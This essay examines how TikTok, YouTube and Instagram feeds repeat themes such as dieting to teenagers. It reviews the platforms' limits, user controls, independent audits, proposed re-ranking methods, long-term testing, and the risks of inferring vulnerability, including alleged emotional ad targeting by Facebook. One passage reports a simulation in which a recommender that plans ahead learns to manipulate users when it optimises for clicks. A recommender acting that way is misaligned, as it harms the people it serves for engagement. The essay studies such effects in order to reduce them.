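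YouTube chose these categories with its Youth and Families Advisory Committee, made up of outside experts in subjects such as child development and children's media. They looked for videos that were "innocuous in a single view" but might cause problems for some young viewers when repeated, according to YouTube's *Building content recommendations to meet the unique needs of teens and tweens*. Allison Briscoe-Smith, a clinician on the committee, argued that seeing more content that idealises unhealthy standards can affect how some teenagers see themselves.

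In March 2025, Beser and Graham announced limits on three more categories: bad financial advice, delinquent or other negative behaviour (such as cheating on a test), and videos that portray teenagers as cruel or encourage them to ridicule people. In *Building content recommendations to meet the unique needs of teens and pre-teens*, YouTube attributes the expansion to "continued evaluation" and expert advice, but doesn't include results from that evaluation. It also leaves out the same details as TikTok, including how many videos a teenager can see before the limit applies and over what period.

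A list of categories also leaves gaps. Neither company has listed the "manosphere", a group of online communities that promote male dominance and hostility to feminism. *Recommending Toxicity*, from DCU Anti-Bullying Centre, found that when accounts showed an interest in it, eventually 76% of the videos in their TikTok feeds and 78% in their YouTube Shorts feeds were problematic or toxic.

### Instagram and Pinterest

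Instagram seems to rely more on judging single posts. In its EU risk assessments, Meta says it avoids amplifying particularly sensitive posts even if its rules allow them, and limits the visibility of sensitive topics in search results. Chapman and Steinberg's summary of these measures doesn't include an automatic limit on repeating a permitted theme.

Keeping sensitive posts out of recommendations would also stop the feed from repeating them, if Instagram could recognise them. In Meta's study of teenagers' feeds, its tools missed nearly all such posts. The risk assessments, as Chapman and Steinberg describe them, offer little evidence about whether Meta's measures work.

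Less is clear about Pinterest, whose prevalence measure counts only content that breaks its rules.

### Can users change their own feeds?

TikTok also lets users adjust their own feeds. They can filter out videos by keyword, press "Not Interested" on a video, or refresh their feed, after which TikTok treats them like a new user until it has learned from what they watch next. Manage Topics lets them change how often broad subjects such as travel and sports appear, but not remove a subject entirely.

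In *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), Kaplan, Patel and colleagues tested whether skipping videos or pressing "Not Interested" works in TikTok's mobile app. They set up test accounts to show interest in cooking, fitness or sports betting. On each account, they searched for the topic, watched 25 results, and then scrolled through 200 videos in the feed, watching those on the topic and skipping the rest. Cooking and sports betting each reached 44.5% of the feed, and fitness reached 38%. In a comparison account where they skipped every video, cooking made up 8.5% and the other two topics 1.5% each.

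The researchers then copied these viewing histories to new accounts by sending TikTok the same data that the original accounts had sent. Because the copies started with the same history, the researchers could see what would happen if one user reacted in different ways.

In a preliminary test with cooking, the copied accounts scrolled through another 200 videos. Cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching it, 16% for those that skipped it, and 4.75% for those that pressed "Not Interested". The last share did not differ significantly from that in a feed with no personalisation. At 4.75% of 200 videos, each account pressed the button only about ten times.

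The main experiment had five runs for each topic. After 200 videos of skipping or pressing "Not Interested", some accounts went back to watching the topic while matching accounts continued as before. Kaplan and colleagues called it a "relapse" if the accounts that went back then received significantly more videos on the topic.

| Topic | Runs in which "Not Interested" worked better than skipping | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not Interested" |
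|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The "relapse" in this test came after the accounts had started watching every video on the topic again. One would expect a recommender to respond to that, so the result doesn't show that TikTok brings back an unwanted topic by itself. The study also didn't compare these accounts with new ones that had just started watching the topic, which would have been a better test of whether an old interest still affects TikTok's recommendations. Even so, someone recovering from an eating disorder might undo weeks of pressing "Not Interested" by watching dieting videos on one bad evening.

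"Not Interested" did significantly better in ten of the 15 runs, even though the accounts watched each video before pressing the button, and watching signals interest to TikTok. The overall pattern is more convincing than any single run because videos in the same feed aren't independent.

Real users may benefit less from the button, which is hidden in the "Share" menu or behind a long press, and few people would use it on every unwanted video. Kaplan and colleagues say their results don't contradict users who find the button ineffective, because a large reduction can still leave more videos on a topic than a user wants. The study didn't test dieting or self-harm videos, which some users find hard to stop watching.

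### What the companies' figures measure

Most of the numbers platforms publish measure activity. TikTok reported that 2,619,937 users in the EU had filtered hashtags or keywords by March 2025. Chapman and Steinberg point out that this doesn't show whether the filters work. A high number could mean that people find the tool useful, or that their feeds keep showing them things they don't want. Meta reported that Facebook removed 6.8 million posts about suicide, self-injury and eating disorders in the first quarter of 2025, but those posts broke its rules, so the number doesn't measure the repetition of permitted posts.

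Companies do collect more useful data. Chapman and Steinberg examined internal documents from American lawsuits, including TikTok's figures on use of its screen-time tools between January 2024 and January 2025. Between 77% and 91% of users had the daily limit reminder, which was on by default, but only about 1.5% had adopted screen-time breaks. These tools limit time rather than themes, but the gap gives good reason to doubt that optional controls will protect many people. Yet the four largest platform companies have been moving away from protective defaults and towards tools such as parental controls, according to LSE's *More work needed for regulation to drive systemic change*.

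The documents also suggest that TikTok's leaders would let its screen-time tools reduce time spent on the app by no more than 5%, or about 12 minutes a day for a teenager who spent 242 minutes there. A similar limit on the time lost to dispersion could prevent TikTok from breaking up a theme that keeps people watching, but the documents don't show whether it has one. They mostly support the plaintiffs' case, and the companies say they haven't had a full opportunity to present their own evidence.

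European regulators have not settled whether dispersion works either. For its July 2026 report, the European Board for Digital Services (2026), which brings together national regulators, used platforms' risk assessments and independent audits to describe the measures platforms use. It declined to call any of them "best" or even "good" practice, and it did not assess whether platforms had complied with the law. In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design breached the Digital Services Act, and an EU official spoke of "really serious shortcomings" in several of the company's risk assessments, RTÉ reports. That case mainly concerns compulsive use, which a feed can encourage even when its themes are varied.

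### Independent tests of safety tools

In June 2026, researchers at New York University and Northeastern University published *Broken, Buried, or Missing*, a review of 86 child safety features on Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. They used test accounts to check whether each feature worked as described and whether a child could realistically use it. According to Northeastern University's *Most social media child safety features fail the test, Northeastern research finds*, only 35 features passed, while 34 didn't work properly or were easy to get around, nine never appeared, and eight were too hard to find.

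Duffy's *More than half of social media child safety features aren't working* reports failure rates of 73% for Snapchat, 66% for Instagram, 55% for YouTube and 50% for TikTok. Meta called the review "fundamentally flawed" and said some features may have seemed missing because nothing in the test had triggered them. The campaign group Heat Initiative was one of the publishers, according to Engadget's *Half of social media child safety features don't work, report claims*, so the researchers' definition of failure deserves a careful reading. An earlier review involving some of the same researchers judged 64% of the Instagram tools it tested ineffective, according to Fairplay's *Instagram Teen Accounts fail to protect children* (2025).

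These failure rates don't show whether dispersion works. The features that Duffy and Northeastern University describe include search filters, messaging restrictions and break reminders, but not limits on repeated recommendations. Such limits would also be difficult to test in the same way, because a tester can see whether a break reminder appears but not where the platform replaced a video in the feed.

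A New York Times reporter came closer to testing dispersion in late June 2026, in an article that The Star reprinted as *Many child safety features on social apps don’t work, report finds* (2026). By then, TikTok had removed the harmful search suggestions that the researchers had reported. But after a few searches about dieting, the suggested content for the reporter's teenage account was full of images of thin young women and posts that praised not eating. Amnesty International had also seen no sign of dispersion in its French accounts in 2025.

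These observations make it hard to believe that TikTok's limits are strict, but they don't prove the limits have no effect. The reporter used one account and gave no counts, and some of the posts probably broke TikTok's rules, which would be a failure of moderation rather than of the limits. We also don't know what the feeds would have contained without the limits. If dispersion reduced the share of dieting videos from 60% to 40%, the feed would still look saturated.

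### The case for moderate limits

Grover and Wang say that keeping feeds from becoming too narrow is an inherent challenge for any recommendation system, and that TikTok is still working on it. TikTok and YouTube also want to leave room for legitimate interests. Yalda Uhls, a member of YouTube's advisory committee, argues that choosing what to watch is healthy for teenagers because it lets them explore their interests and see other perspectives.

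A single limit on a topic may not suit every user. Suppose a platform limits fitness videos to 10% of a feed. A teenage runner who watches 200 videos a day, 80 of them about running, would lose 60 videos they enjoy. A teenager with an eating disorder might benefit from losing the same 60.

These difficulties are a good reason to keep limits moderate and to expect early mistakes, but they don't explain why results haven't been published. By late 2026, TikTok had been working on dispersion for almost five years and YouTube had been using its limits for almost three. A company might reasonably keep its thresholds secret so that creators can't design videos to avoid them. It could still publish how much the limits reduced a theme's share of what users saw, especially for the users who saw the most of it.

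YouTube's limits apply only to teenagers under 18, so outsiders could partly test whether they work by comparing accounts registered as 17- and 18-year-olds. They could give the accounts the same viewing history and count only videos that YouTube allows minors to watch. Suppose videos comparing bodies made up 20% of the younger accounts' feeds and 30% of the older ones', while cooking videos, which the limits don't cover, made up 28% and 30%. The limits would then account for roughly eight of the ten percentage points, since cooking videos differ by two points without them.

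The companies could find out more directly by switching off dispersion for a random group of adults and comparing their feeds with everyone else's. TikTok has already run this kind of randomised test to measure how much its screen-time tools reduced the time people spent on the app.

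## How could ranking be redesigned to limit the pattern?

The simplest redesign caps how many videos of one category can appear in a given stretch of the feed. TikTok and YouTube appear to use rules like this. Researchers have proposed more ambitious methods, including some that predict how a feed will change a person's tastes and others that adjust the feed to how vulnerable the person seems. They have tested nearly all of these methods on old data or simulated users.

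### A cap on each category

Suppose a platform has ten slots to fill, and the six highest-scoring videos are all about dieting. Without a cap on dieting videos, the feed shows all six and four videos on other topics. With a cap of two, it shows the two highest-scoring dieting videos and eight videos on other topics.

| | No cap | Cap of two |
|---|---|---|
| Dieting videos | 6 | 2 |
| Exposure share | 60% | 20% |
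| Summed score of dieting videos | 5.10 | 1.78 |
| Summed score of other videos | 3.00 | 5.68 |
| Total score | 8.10 | 7.46 |

The cap cuts the exposure share by two-thirds and lowers the total score by 7.9%. The loss is this small only because the replacements score nearly as high as the videos they replace. If the other videos' scores started at 0.50, the loss would be about 25%. A cap therefore reduces the total score most for users with a strong interest in one subject.

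A cap of two in ten still allows 40 dieting videos a day for someone who watches 200. If the count restarts with each batch, a user can also see four in a row, two at the end of one batch and two at the start of the next. Counting over the last ten videos, whichever batch they came from, would prevent this. A daily limit would reduce the total. With a limit of 15, a user who got two in every ten would see no more after about the 75th video of the day. But researchers haven't compared the effects of different daily amounts, so nobody knows whether 15 is too high or lower than necessary.

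A softer rule lowers a video's score according to how many videos from its category the feed has already selected. If each earlier dieting video takes 0.05 off the next one's score, the example feed contains four dieting videos and loses only 3% of its total score. But a strong enough preference outweighs the penalty, so the rule does least for the people who find it hardest to stop watching dieting videos.

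Both rules need category labels and a record of what the user has recently seen, but no information about the user's health. Their main weakness is that they keep the highest-scoring videos in a category, and scores mostly reflect expected engagement. If a platform put recovery stories and diet tips in one category, two gripping diet clips could displace every recovery story. Separate categories would help if the classifier could distinguish them, which is difficult when many recovery posts also include calorie counts or body comparisons.

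### Asking a language model to reorder the list

*Re-ranking Using Large Language Models for Mitigating Exposure to Harmful Content* (Oak, Haroon and colleagues, 2025) describes a method meant to move harmful items to the end of a list without removing any. A language model compares two items at a time and picks the more harmful one, or neither. An item gets a point each time it is picked, and the method then sorts the list from the fewest points to the most. A list of 20 contains 190 pairs, so comparing each pair in both orders takes 380 queries. For someone who watches 200 videos a day, ranked in lists of 20, that would be 3,800 queries a day.

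The researchers tested this offline on randomly drawn lists of 20 YouTube videos, using only the text that accompanied each video. They varied the harmful share from 10% to 50% and made 100 lists for each share. The table gives the average position of the first harmful video for the model after it had seen a few examples of harmful content, for OpenAI's standard moderation tool, and for a perfect ordering.

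| Harmful share of the list | Original order | OpenAI's moderation tool | Language model | Perfect order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.4 | 9.3 | 11.7 | 19 |
| 30% | 2.9 | 4.1 | 5.4 | 15 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 11 |

The language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, did better than the moderation tool, but when 30% of the videos were harmful, it still left a harmful video near the top of a typical list. A current model would probably do better.

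Oak and colleagues also score each ordering from 0 (the worst possible) to 1 (the best), with most of the weight on the first few items. When 30% of the items were harmful, the score rose from 0.71 to 0.86. They recommend this measure for comparing lists with different shares of harmful items, but I would be wary of that use because the original random order scored 0.87 when 10% of the items were harmful and only 0.49 when 50% were.

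Moving harmful items down a list works best where people rarely reach the bottom, as with search results. If a feed loads 20 videos and someone swipes through all of them, reordering those 20 doesn't change which videos they see, and doing it well would put the harmful ones in a row at the end. To show fewer harmful videos, the platform would have to reorder a much larger pool and show only the top of it.

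The method also needs no data about the user. This protects privacy, but it means the model compares a user's hundredth dieting video with neighbouring videos exactly as it would the first. The model could easily rank recovery stories lower, because a story about an eating disorder will often look more harmful than a football clip. Oak and colleagues acknowledge a risk of over-moderation, and one of their definitions of harm is so broad that it lists game play as addictive and "how to" titles as clickbait.

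### A guarantee about unwanted videos

*You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (De Toni, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) uses a statistical method called conformal risk control to provide a guarantee about how much unwanted material will remain, which neither a cap nor a language model offers. The paper counts a video as unwanted if the user flags it, for instance by pressing a "do not recommend" button.

The system gives each video a score, such as the probability that the user won't flag it, and removes videos below a threshold. To set the threshold, the platform uses past data from n users. Let R be the average share of recommendations that these users would have flagged at a given threshold, and let α be the highest share the platform will accept. It picks the lowest threshold for which

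(n ÷ (n + 1)) × R + 1 ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α

With 999 users and a limit of 1%, R can be at most about 0.9%, which leaves a small margin to allow for the limited data. With only 99 users, R would have to be zero.

If new users resemble past ones, their expected share of flagged videos will be no more than α. This limit applies to the average across users, so individual users can exceed it. If 95 users in 100 flag nothing and the other five each flag four of their 20 recommendations, the average is 1%, which meets a limit of α = 1%.

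Removing videos can leave too few to fill the feed. If the video a user would flag has the highest score, any threshold strict enough to remove it also removes every other video. De Toni and colleagues therefore fill the gaps with videos the user has already watched for long enough without flagging them.

The researchers tested the method offline on records from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, using 5,657 users and more than three million interactions. It kept unwanted videos at or below the chosen level with each of the four scoring models. Ranking quality fell as the limit became stricter, though it fell less when the method replaced videos than when it only removed them. The guarantee failed when they reused unflagged videos without requiring any earlier watch time, because users flagged some of those videos on the second viewing.

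The guarantee covers only flagged items. It ignores the order of videos, and it counts a run of dieting videos as zero risk if the user flags none of them. Most users rarely flag anything. About 71% of the sampled Kuaishou users gave no negative feedback in a month, and the researchers excluded them. Among the rest, 60% flagged fewer than one video in a thousand, which is less than one flag every five days for someone who watches 200 videos a day.

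The replacement rule could make a dieting feed worse. If someone watches dieting videos to the end and never flags them, those videos count as safe replacements, so the system could show them again. De Toni and colleagues recognise that repeating old videos could have unintended effects, and suggest lists chosen by the community or the user as alternatives.

A platform could try to control a different risk, such as the chance that dieting videos exceed 25% of a session. But the basic method works only if the risk never rises as the threshold gets stricter. A stricter threshold could remove low-scoring cooking videos and raise the dieting share, so the platform would need a different filter or a more complicated version of the method.

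### Allowing for tastes that change

Tastes are fixed in that method, whereas Chee and colleagues assume that each choice changes them. In their model, a user's next taste is a weighted mixture of their underlying taste, the item they just chose and their current taste. For a harmless item, their main experiments use weights of 0.15, 0.5 and 0.35, respectively.

To see what this implies, suppose a single number measures someone's taste for dieting content. It starts at 0.2, which is also their underlying taste, and they choose a video at 0.8. Their new taste is

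0.15 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.35 × 0.2 = 0.50

If the user kept choosing such videos, their taste would settle at about 0.66. With fitness videos at 0.5, it would settle at about 0.43. The recommender can therefore influence the user's eventual taste.

The objective is to maximise the probability of a click minus a penalty for the probability that the user ends up with something harmful, both measured after the user's tastes have settled. Chee and colleagues prove that an algorithm can do arbitrarily badly on this objective if it repeatedly picks the best recommendations for the user's present tastes and then works out how those tastes will change. This is because each round treats tastes as fixed, and when tastes are fixed the penalty never affects the recommendations. A platform that regularly updates its estimate of each user's tastes and then optimises for them could make much the same mistake.

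Their algorithm instead calculates how a small change in the recommendations would alter the user's eventual tastes, and adjusts the recommendations to improve the objective. It tends to choose films that users will come to like and that don't resemble harmful ones. In the simulation with film ratings, the probability of harm was 5.5% for action films and 4.5% for comedies, compared with 7.1% and 6.2% under a recommender designed for fixed tastes. Clicks rose in both cases. For fantasy films, the algorithm was no better at preventing harm than the repeated approach and got slightly fewer clicks, so the theoretical failure doesn't always matter in practice.

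The algorithm needs data on each user's underlying tastes and how far each choice shifts them. The simulation used assumed values for the shifts, and a platform that got them wrong could steer people in the wrong direction. The method could also harm people who rely on supportive content, since an algorithm that filters out posts that resemble harmful ones would probably show fewer recovery stories.

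### Ranking by vulnerability

The authors of RankAid, the method proposed in *First, do no harm*, deal with supportive content by rewarding it. RankAid takes the scores from an ordinary recommender and adjusts them according to how vulnerable the user currently seems:

new score = predicted interest − a × v × r + b × v × t

Here v is the user's vulnerability, r is the item's risk and t is its therapeutic value, all between 0 and 1. The weights a and b control the penalty and the reward, and any negative score becomes zero. When v is 0, the ranking doesn't change.

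Suppose both weights are 0.2, as in the main simulation. A bleak film has a predicted interest of 0.80, a risk of 0.8 and a therapeutic value of 0.2. A comforting film has a predicted interest of 0.60, a risk of 0.2 and a therapeutic value of 0.7. For a user at the height of a crisis, the bleak film scores 0.80 − 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.68 and the comforting film scores 0.60 − 0.04 + 0.14 = 0.70, so the comforting film moves ahead. At a vulnerability of 0.5, the bleak film still ranks higher.

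The researchers tested this with the MovieLens film ratings, after asking a language model to act as a psychologist and label 3,882 films. The study included no vulnerable people. Instead, the researchers raised v from 0 to 1.

| Vulnerability | Harmful share of top ten | Therapeutic share of top ten | Ranking accuracy (NDCG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.2% | 53.2% | 0.220 |
| 0.56 | 0% | 93.8% | 0.162 |
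| 1 | 0% | 97.0% | 0.150 |

NDCG measures how well a ranking puts the films that a user rated highly near the top. The paper calls the loss of accuracy slight, but at maximum vulnerability it is almost a third. The same language model supplied both the scores that RankAid used and the labels that the researchers used to judge it, which makes the fall in harmful films less convincing. The test shows that the formula works as intended, but not that it would make a person in crisis feel better.

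RankAid needs an estimate of the user's vulnerability, which the paper assumes will come from another system, such as one that analyses what people write. RankAid does nothing if that system misses a crisis, and it changes the user's feed for no good reason if the system detects one that isn't there. Whether a platform should make such estimates at all is a separate question.

A recovery story could get a high score for both risk and therapeutic value. If the two scores were equal, the penalty and reward would cancel out and the story would keep its original place. Raising the penalty alone would push it down. RankAid also doesn't count what the user has already seen, so it could show comforting videos on one theme all evening.

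### Penalising changes in taste

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues propose a way to predict, before releasing a recommender, how it would change people's tastes. They train a model on past recommendations and users' choices, then use it to simulate how the same users' tastes would change under a new recommender.

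The platform then has to decide which changes in a user's tastes are acceptable. The researchers choose two reference points they consider fairly safe instead of trying to define a bad change. One is the user's initial tastes, and the other is the tastes the user would develop if recommendations were random, as a rough substitute for having no recommender. The system gets credit for showing items that suit the user's current tastes, and also for items that would suit their tastes at each reference point.

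For example, suppose months of recommendations have made someone keen on dieting videos. One such video is worth 0.9 to them now, but would have been worth 0.2 under their initial tastes and 0.3 after a random feed. Adding the three values with equal weights gives a score of 1.4. A cooking video worth 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5 on the same measures scores 1.7, so it ranks higher. The system therefore gains less by making someone keen on a subject and then recommending videos about it.

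The researchers tested this on simulated users, whom they designed to be more predictable, and so easier to engage, if they had certain tastes. They compared recommenders that planned ahead with ones that considered only the next step. These are the total values of what each recommender led users to choose, judged by three sets of tastes:

| Recommender | Current tastes | Initial tastes | Tastes after a random feed |
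|---|---|---|---|
| Next step only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Next step only, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Plans ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the recommender that planned ahead got the most engagement, but users ended up choosing items that had slightly negative value by their initial preferences. The penalty largely fixed this but reduced engagement by about 30%. When the researchers trained the recommender on predicted users instead, as a real platform would probably have to, the penalty reduced engagement by only about 14%. The prediction model overestimated the unpenalised recommender's total across the three measures, giving 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. But it still ranked the penalised version higher, which is what a platform would most need to know before release.

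The method needs long individual histories and an assumption about how tastes lead to choices. Its biggest problem is that it treats a person's initial tastes as fairly safe. If a teenager is already preoccupied with dieting when they join an app, the penalty could help to keep dieting videos in their feed. It could also discourage a change for the better, such as a growing interest in recovery stories. Carroll and colleagues accept that their list of safe changes is incomplete and that the method will penalise some harmless ones.

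### Limits that last

Another option is to give the recommender a budget for a whole week or month. With w for the watch time from each video and c equal to 1 for a dieting video and 0 for anything else, the task is to

maximise the expected total of w, subject to: expected total of c ≤ budget

A common way to enforce the budget is to subtract a penalty from the scores of dieting videos, raising it when the total is over budget and lowering it when the total is under. In the cap example, the best dieting video scores 0.90 and the best alternative 0.78, so a penalty of 0.15 would put the alternative first. Once the total dropped below the budget, the penalty might fall to 0.10, and the dieting video would return to the top.

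*Regret-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a similar problem, which it calls replay. A system suppresses certain content after signs of harm, but when the penalty fades and the same situation recurs, it can repeat the harmful sequence. To test for replay, the researchers expose a system to a harmful episode, let the penalty decay, and recreate the situation without further training. This controlled test can isolate the fault, but it can't show how often replay happens on real platforms. Their remedy is to build a lasting memory of past harm into the environment that the recommender acts on.

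A ranking system with a lasting memory would suit someone who repeatedly relapses, since one bad evening wouldn't restore the old feed. It could also let a passing interest limit what someone sees for months. Each user would need their own budget, because a budget that limits only the average across users lets a few people go far over it while everyone else stays under.

*CIRS* (2022) learns from past interactions how overexposure to similar items affects a user's satisfaction, then trains the recommender on simulated users who respond in the same way. This could break up a theme that people are tired of, but it would do little for someone who finds dieting videos distressing and still watches every one.

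In principle, a recommender that plans ahead could also arrange a sequence for the user's benefit. Stray and colleagues give the example of educational software that adapts the order of lessons to what a pupil understands. They note that platforms have mostly used such planning to increase long-term engagement. Planning for well-being would need a measure of well-being. Kasirzadeh and Evans showed in simulation how a system that plans ahead can learn to manipulate people if the measure is clicks instead.

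### Measuring slow effects

Simulations can't settle which of these designs would help real people. A platform could test them with a long-running holdout, keeping a random group of users on the old ranking for months while everyone else gets the new one. A holdout can detect effects that develop too slowly for an ordinary test, though it doesn't limit the pattern by itself.

The failed sleep-reminder campaign is a good argument for such tests because its effects lasted for weeks after it ended. Luo and colleagues argue that standard tests measure how users respond to a change but can miss how the recommender responds to the users.

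A cap could have delayed effects of this kind in either direction. Users who see fewer dieting videos give the recommender fewer signs of interest in them, so it may come to suggest fewer even without the cap. But the cap also keeps the most gripping dieting videos. If people watch those for longer, the recommender's estimate of their interest in dieting may rise, and the theme could return strongly if the platform lifted the cap.

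Longer tests are possible. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (2023) reports an experiment in which real users received podcast recommendations ranked by predicted long-term value. In the eighth week, these users listened to podcasts for 1.7% longer than the comparison group. The paper warns that early measurements might severely underestimate the eventual effect. The experiment measured listening, but researchers testing a safer feed would also have to ask people how they were doing.

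Companies have practical reasons to avoid such tests. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024), which tested a system on a Chinese video platform with tens of millions of users, reports that long-term experiments weren't feasible there because the business and its competitors might change. *Multi-Objective Recommender Systems* (2022), a survey, found little published industry work on long-term effects and notes that detecting them can take large samples. Large platforms have enough users for this, since by the usual rule of thumb for sample sizes, two groups of 100,000 could detect a difference of about 0.013 standard deviations.

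People who leave during the test are harder to account for. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) shows that short-term results can mislead when some kinds of user leave sooner than others. Suppose dieting content makes up 2% of the feed for 950 users and 42% for another 50, for an average of 4%. If half of the 50 quit, the average among the remaining users falls to about 3%, although nobody's feed has changed. The platform should therefore compare everyone it originally assigned to each group, and try to survey those who left.

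A holdout also keeps some people on a feed that the company suspects is worse for them. The test would be easier to justify if it included only adults, had a fixed end date and stopped early if one group did clearly worse. The platform could randomly assign participants to no cap or to a cap of one, two or four dieting videos in every ten, and keep each rule for six months. Besides measuring exposure shares and well-being, it should count the recovery videos each group saw, since a cap that removed most of them might do more harm than good.

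## Should a platform infer who is vulnerable in order to protect them?

A platform can cap the number of dieting videos it shows without knowing anything about the viewer. Harm from targeting is harder to prevent because the platform needs some idea of who is susceptible. RankAid relies on another system to identify those people.

### Four ways to decide whom to protect

Age is the simplest basis for deciding whom to protect. EU law forbids platforms to target ads at minors through profiling, and the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) advises that age checks be proportionate and collect little data. But age is only loosely related to susceptibility. A rule for under-18s restricts many teenagers who don't need protection, and it stops protecting people when they turn 18, even if they are still ill.

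Users could instead tell the platform what they need. Someone might say they are recovering from an eating disorder, or ask for fewer videos about weight without giving a reason. This is much more precise than going by age, but it misses people who don't think they have a problem or never find the setting. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) similarly argues in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law the European Commission proposed in November 2026, leaves too much responsibility with users.

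A platform that infers vulnerability from behaviour could reach people who don't disclose it. It might look for long pauses on sad videos, searches about weight, or hours of viewing late at night. But a student dietitian and a teenager with anorexia could have similar search and viewing histories, so the platform could mistake one for the other.

The remaining option is to protect everyone by default. This requires no personal information and misses nobody, but people who don't need the protection also have to live with its drawbacks. In the European Parliament, the Social Democrats want non-personalised recommendations to be the default on social media, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*. The Commission has proposed only letting users switch off addictive features.

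### Why most flags would be wrong

Suppose 3% of a million teenagers are vulnerable, and a detector flags 80% of them (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 95% of the others alone (its specificity). It would produce

- 0.80 × 30,000 = 24,000 correct flags
- 0.05 × 970,000 = 48,500 wrong flags

Only about one in three flagged teenagers is vulnerable, and the detector still misses 6,000 who are. Teenagers who aren't vulnerable outnumber those who are by 32 to one, so even a low error rate among them produces more false flags than a high success rate among the vulnerable produces correct ones.

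A test on a sample in which half the teenagers were vulnerable would hide this problem, because 94% of the same detector's flags would be correct. In the full population, catching every vulnerable teenager would raise the share of correct flags only from 33% to 38%, while raising specificity to 99% would bring it to 71%. A platform that wants fewer wrong flags should therefore work mainly on specificity, though a stricter threshold usually means missing more people who need help.

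Repeated checks make things worse. If the platform ran the detector every week and its errors were independent, about 93% of the teenagers who weren't vulnerable would be wrongly flagged at least once in a year. In practice, the detector would probably keep making errors about the same people, such as the student dietitian. Fewer people would be wrongly flagged, but some would stay flagged almost permanently.

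### What a wrong flag costs

Whether one correct flag in three is good enough depends on what the platform does after flagging someone. Suppose that protecting a vulnerable teenager does one unit of good, and protecting someone who doesn't need it does some harm, measured in the same units. The table shows the net benefit across the million teenagers.

| Cost to each person who doesn't need protection | Protect only those flagged | Protect everyone |
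|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | +23,952 | +29,030 |
| 0.1 | +19,150 | −67,000 |
| 1 | −24,500 | −940,000 |

The lowest level of harm might apply if the platform replaced a few dieting videos a day with others that the teenager liked nearly as much. The platform would then do better to protect everyone without using the detector. The middle level might apply if a runner lost most of their running videos. The detector is useful in this case because it spares most people that loss. The highest level might apply if the platform locked the account or told the teenager's parents that their child seemed to have an eating disorder. The platform would then do better to leave everyone alone than to act on the flags.

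With this detector, inference is the best of the three options only if the response's burden is between about 0.0065 and 0.49 units. These figures are invented, but they show that inference is hardest to justify when the response is either severe or so mild that the platform could apply it to everyone.

The calculation also leaves out two harms. A severe response can hurt even correctly flagged teenagers, for instance if a parent reacts with anger. The platform also has to profile all one million teenagers to find the 24,000, and a privacy loss of just 0.024 units per teenager would cancel the whole benefit of the correct flags.

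### Selling to teenagers when they feel insecure

A platform that can tell when a teenager feels insecure can use the information to sell them things. In RankAid's formula, changing one minus sign to a plus would push risky items up the feed, most of all for the most vulnerable users.

In 2017, The Australian reported on a leaked 23-page Facebook document about young people in Australia and New Zealand. Facebook confirmed the document was real, according to SiliconANGLE's *Report reveals Facebook document that could help advertisers target insecure kids* (2017). The document allegedly described how advertisers could target "moments when young people need a confidence boost", including when they felt "worthless" or "insecure". It also reportedly described how Facebook could detect such feelings from posts, pictures and online activity. The data covered 1.9 million high school students, 1.5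 million tertiary students and 3 million young workers, BetaNews reports.

In *Comments on Research and Ad Targeting*, Facebook called the article's premise misleading and denied offering tools to target people by emotional state. It said an Australian researcher had done the analysis to help marketers understand how people express themselves, that the data was anonymous and aggregated, and that nobody had ever used it to target ads. It also admitted the research had not gone through its usual review process.

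This denial doesn't rule out a less precise kind of targeting. BetaNews quotes a finding from the document that Monday to Thursday is "about building confidence", while people broadcast their achievements at the weekend. An advertiser could use that pattern to time a campaign without identifying any insecure teenagers. Aggregation protects individual privacy, but an advertiser can still exploit a weakness that many people share.

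Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook employee, made a much stronger claim to the US Senate in April 2025. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, she said the company let advertisers know when teenagers were depressed, and that advertisers targeted girls who were worried about their bodies with weight-loss ads. She suggested that a girl who deleted a selfie might look like a good prospect for a beauty product.

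Wynn-Williams (2025), in *Questions for the Record for Sarah Wynn-Williams*, adds that such targeting was widespread throughout her time at the company. She says it combined posts (including deleted ones), photos and private conversations with information from data brokers. Her account contradicts Facebook's 2017 statement. It carries some weight because she worked there and spent many hours with its executives, but the documents she cites are weaker evidence. One is a patent application for determining personality traits such as emotional stability, which doesn't prove that the company used the method. Another is marketing research from 2016 on how brands could "tap into emotions", which advertisers could do without knowing how any individual felt.

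Records of which ads the company showed to which teenagers, and when, could help settle the dispute. Facebook and Instagram said they would stop letting advertisers target under-18s by their interests (Fortune, 2021). But a system that ranks ads by the predicted chance of a click may still learn that some teenagers respond to weight-loss ads, even if no advertiser asks to target those teenagers.

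### When a guess becomes health data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits organisations from processing health data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. This rule may also apply when a platform only infers that someone has an eating disorder.

In 2022, the EU's highest court ruled that the GDPR's restrictions cover data "liable indirectly to reveal" sensitive facts, including facts about health, according to Inside Privacy. The case concerned the publication of partners' names, from which readers could deduce someone's sexual orientation. In a case involving Meta, the court applied similar reasoning to records of visits to health-related websites, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie.

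The court went further in a case about a German pharmacist who sold medicines on Amazon. According to the press release for the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-21/23* (2024), a customer's order is health data even if the medicine needs no prescription and is probably, but not certainly, for the customer. The court's Advocate General, who advises it before it rules, had taken a narrower view. According to Bird & Bird, he argued that whether an order is health data depends on context, and that one can't infer from such an order that the buyer will take the medicine.

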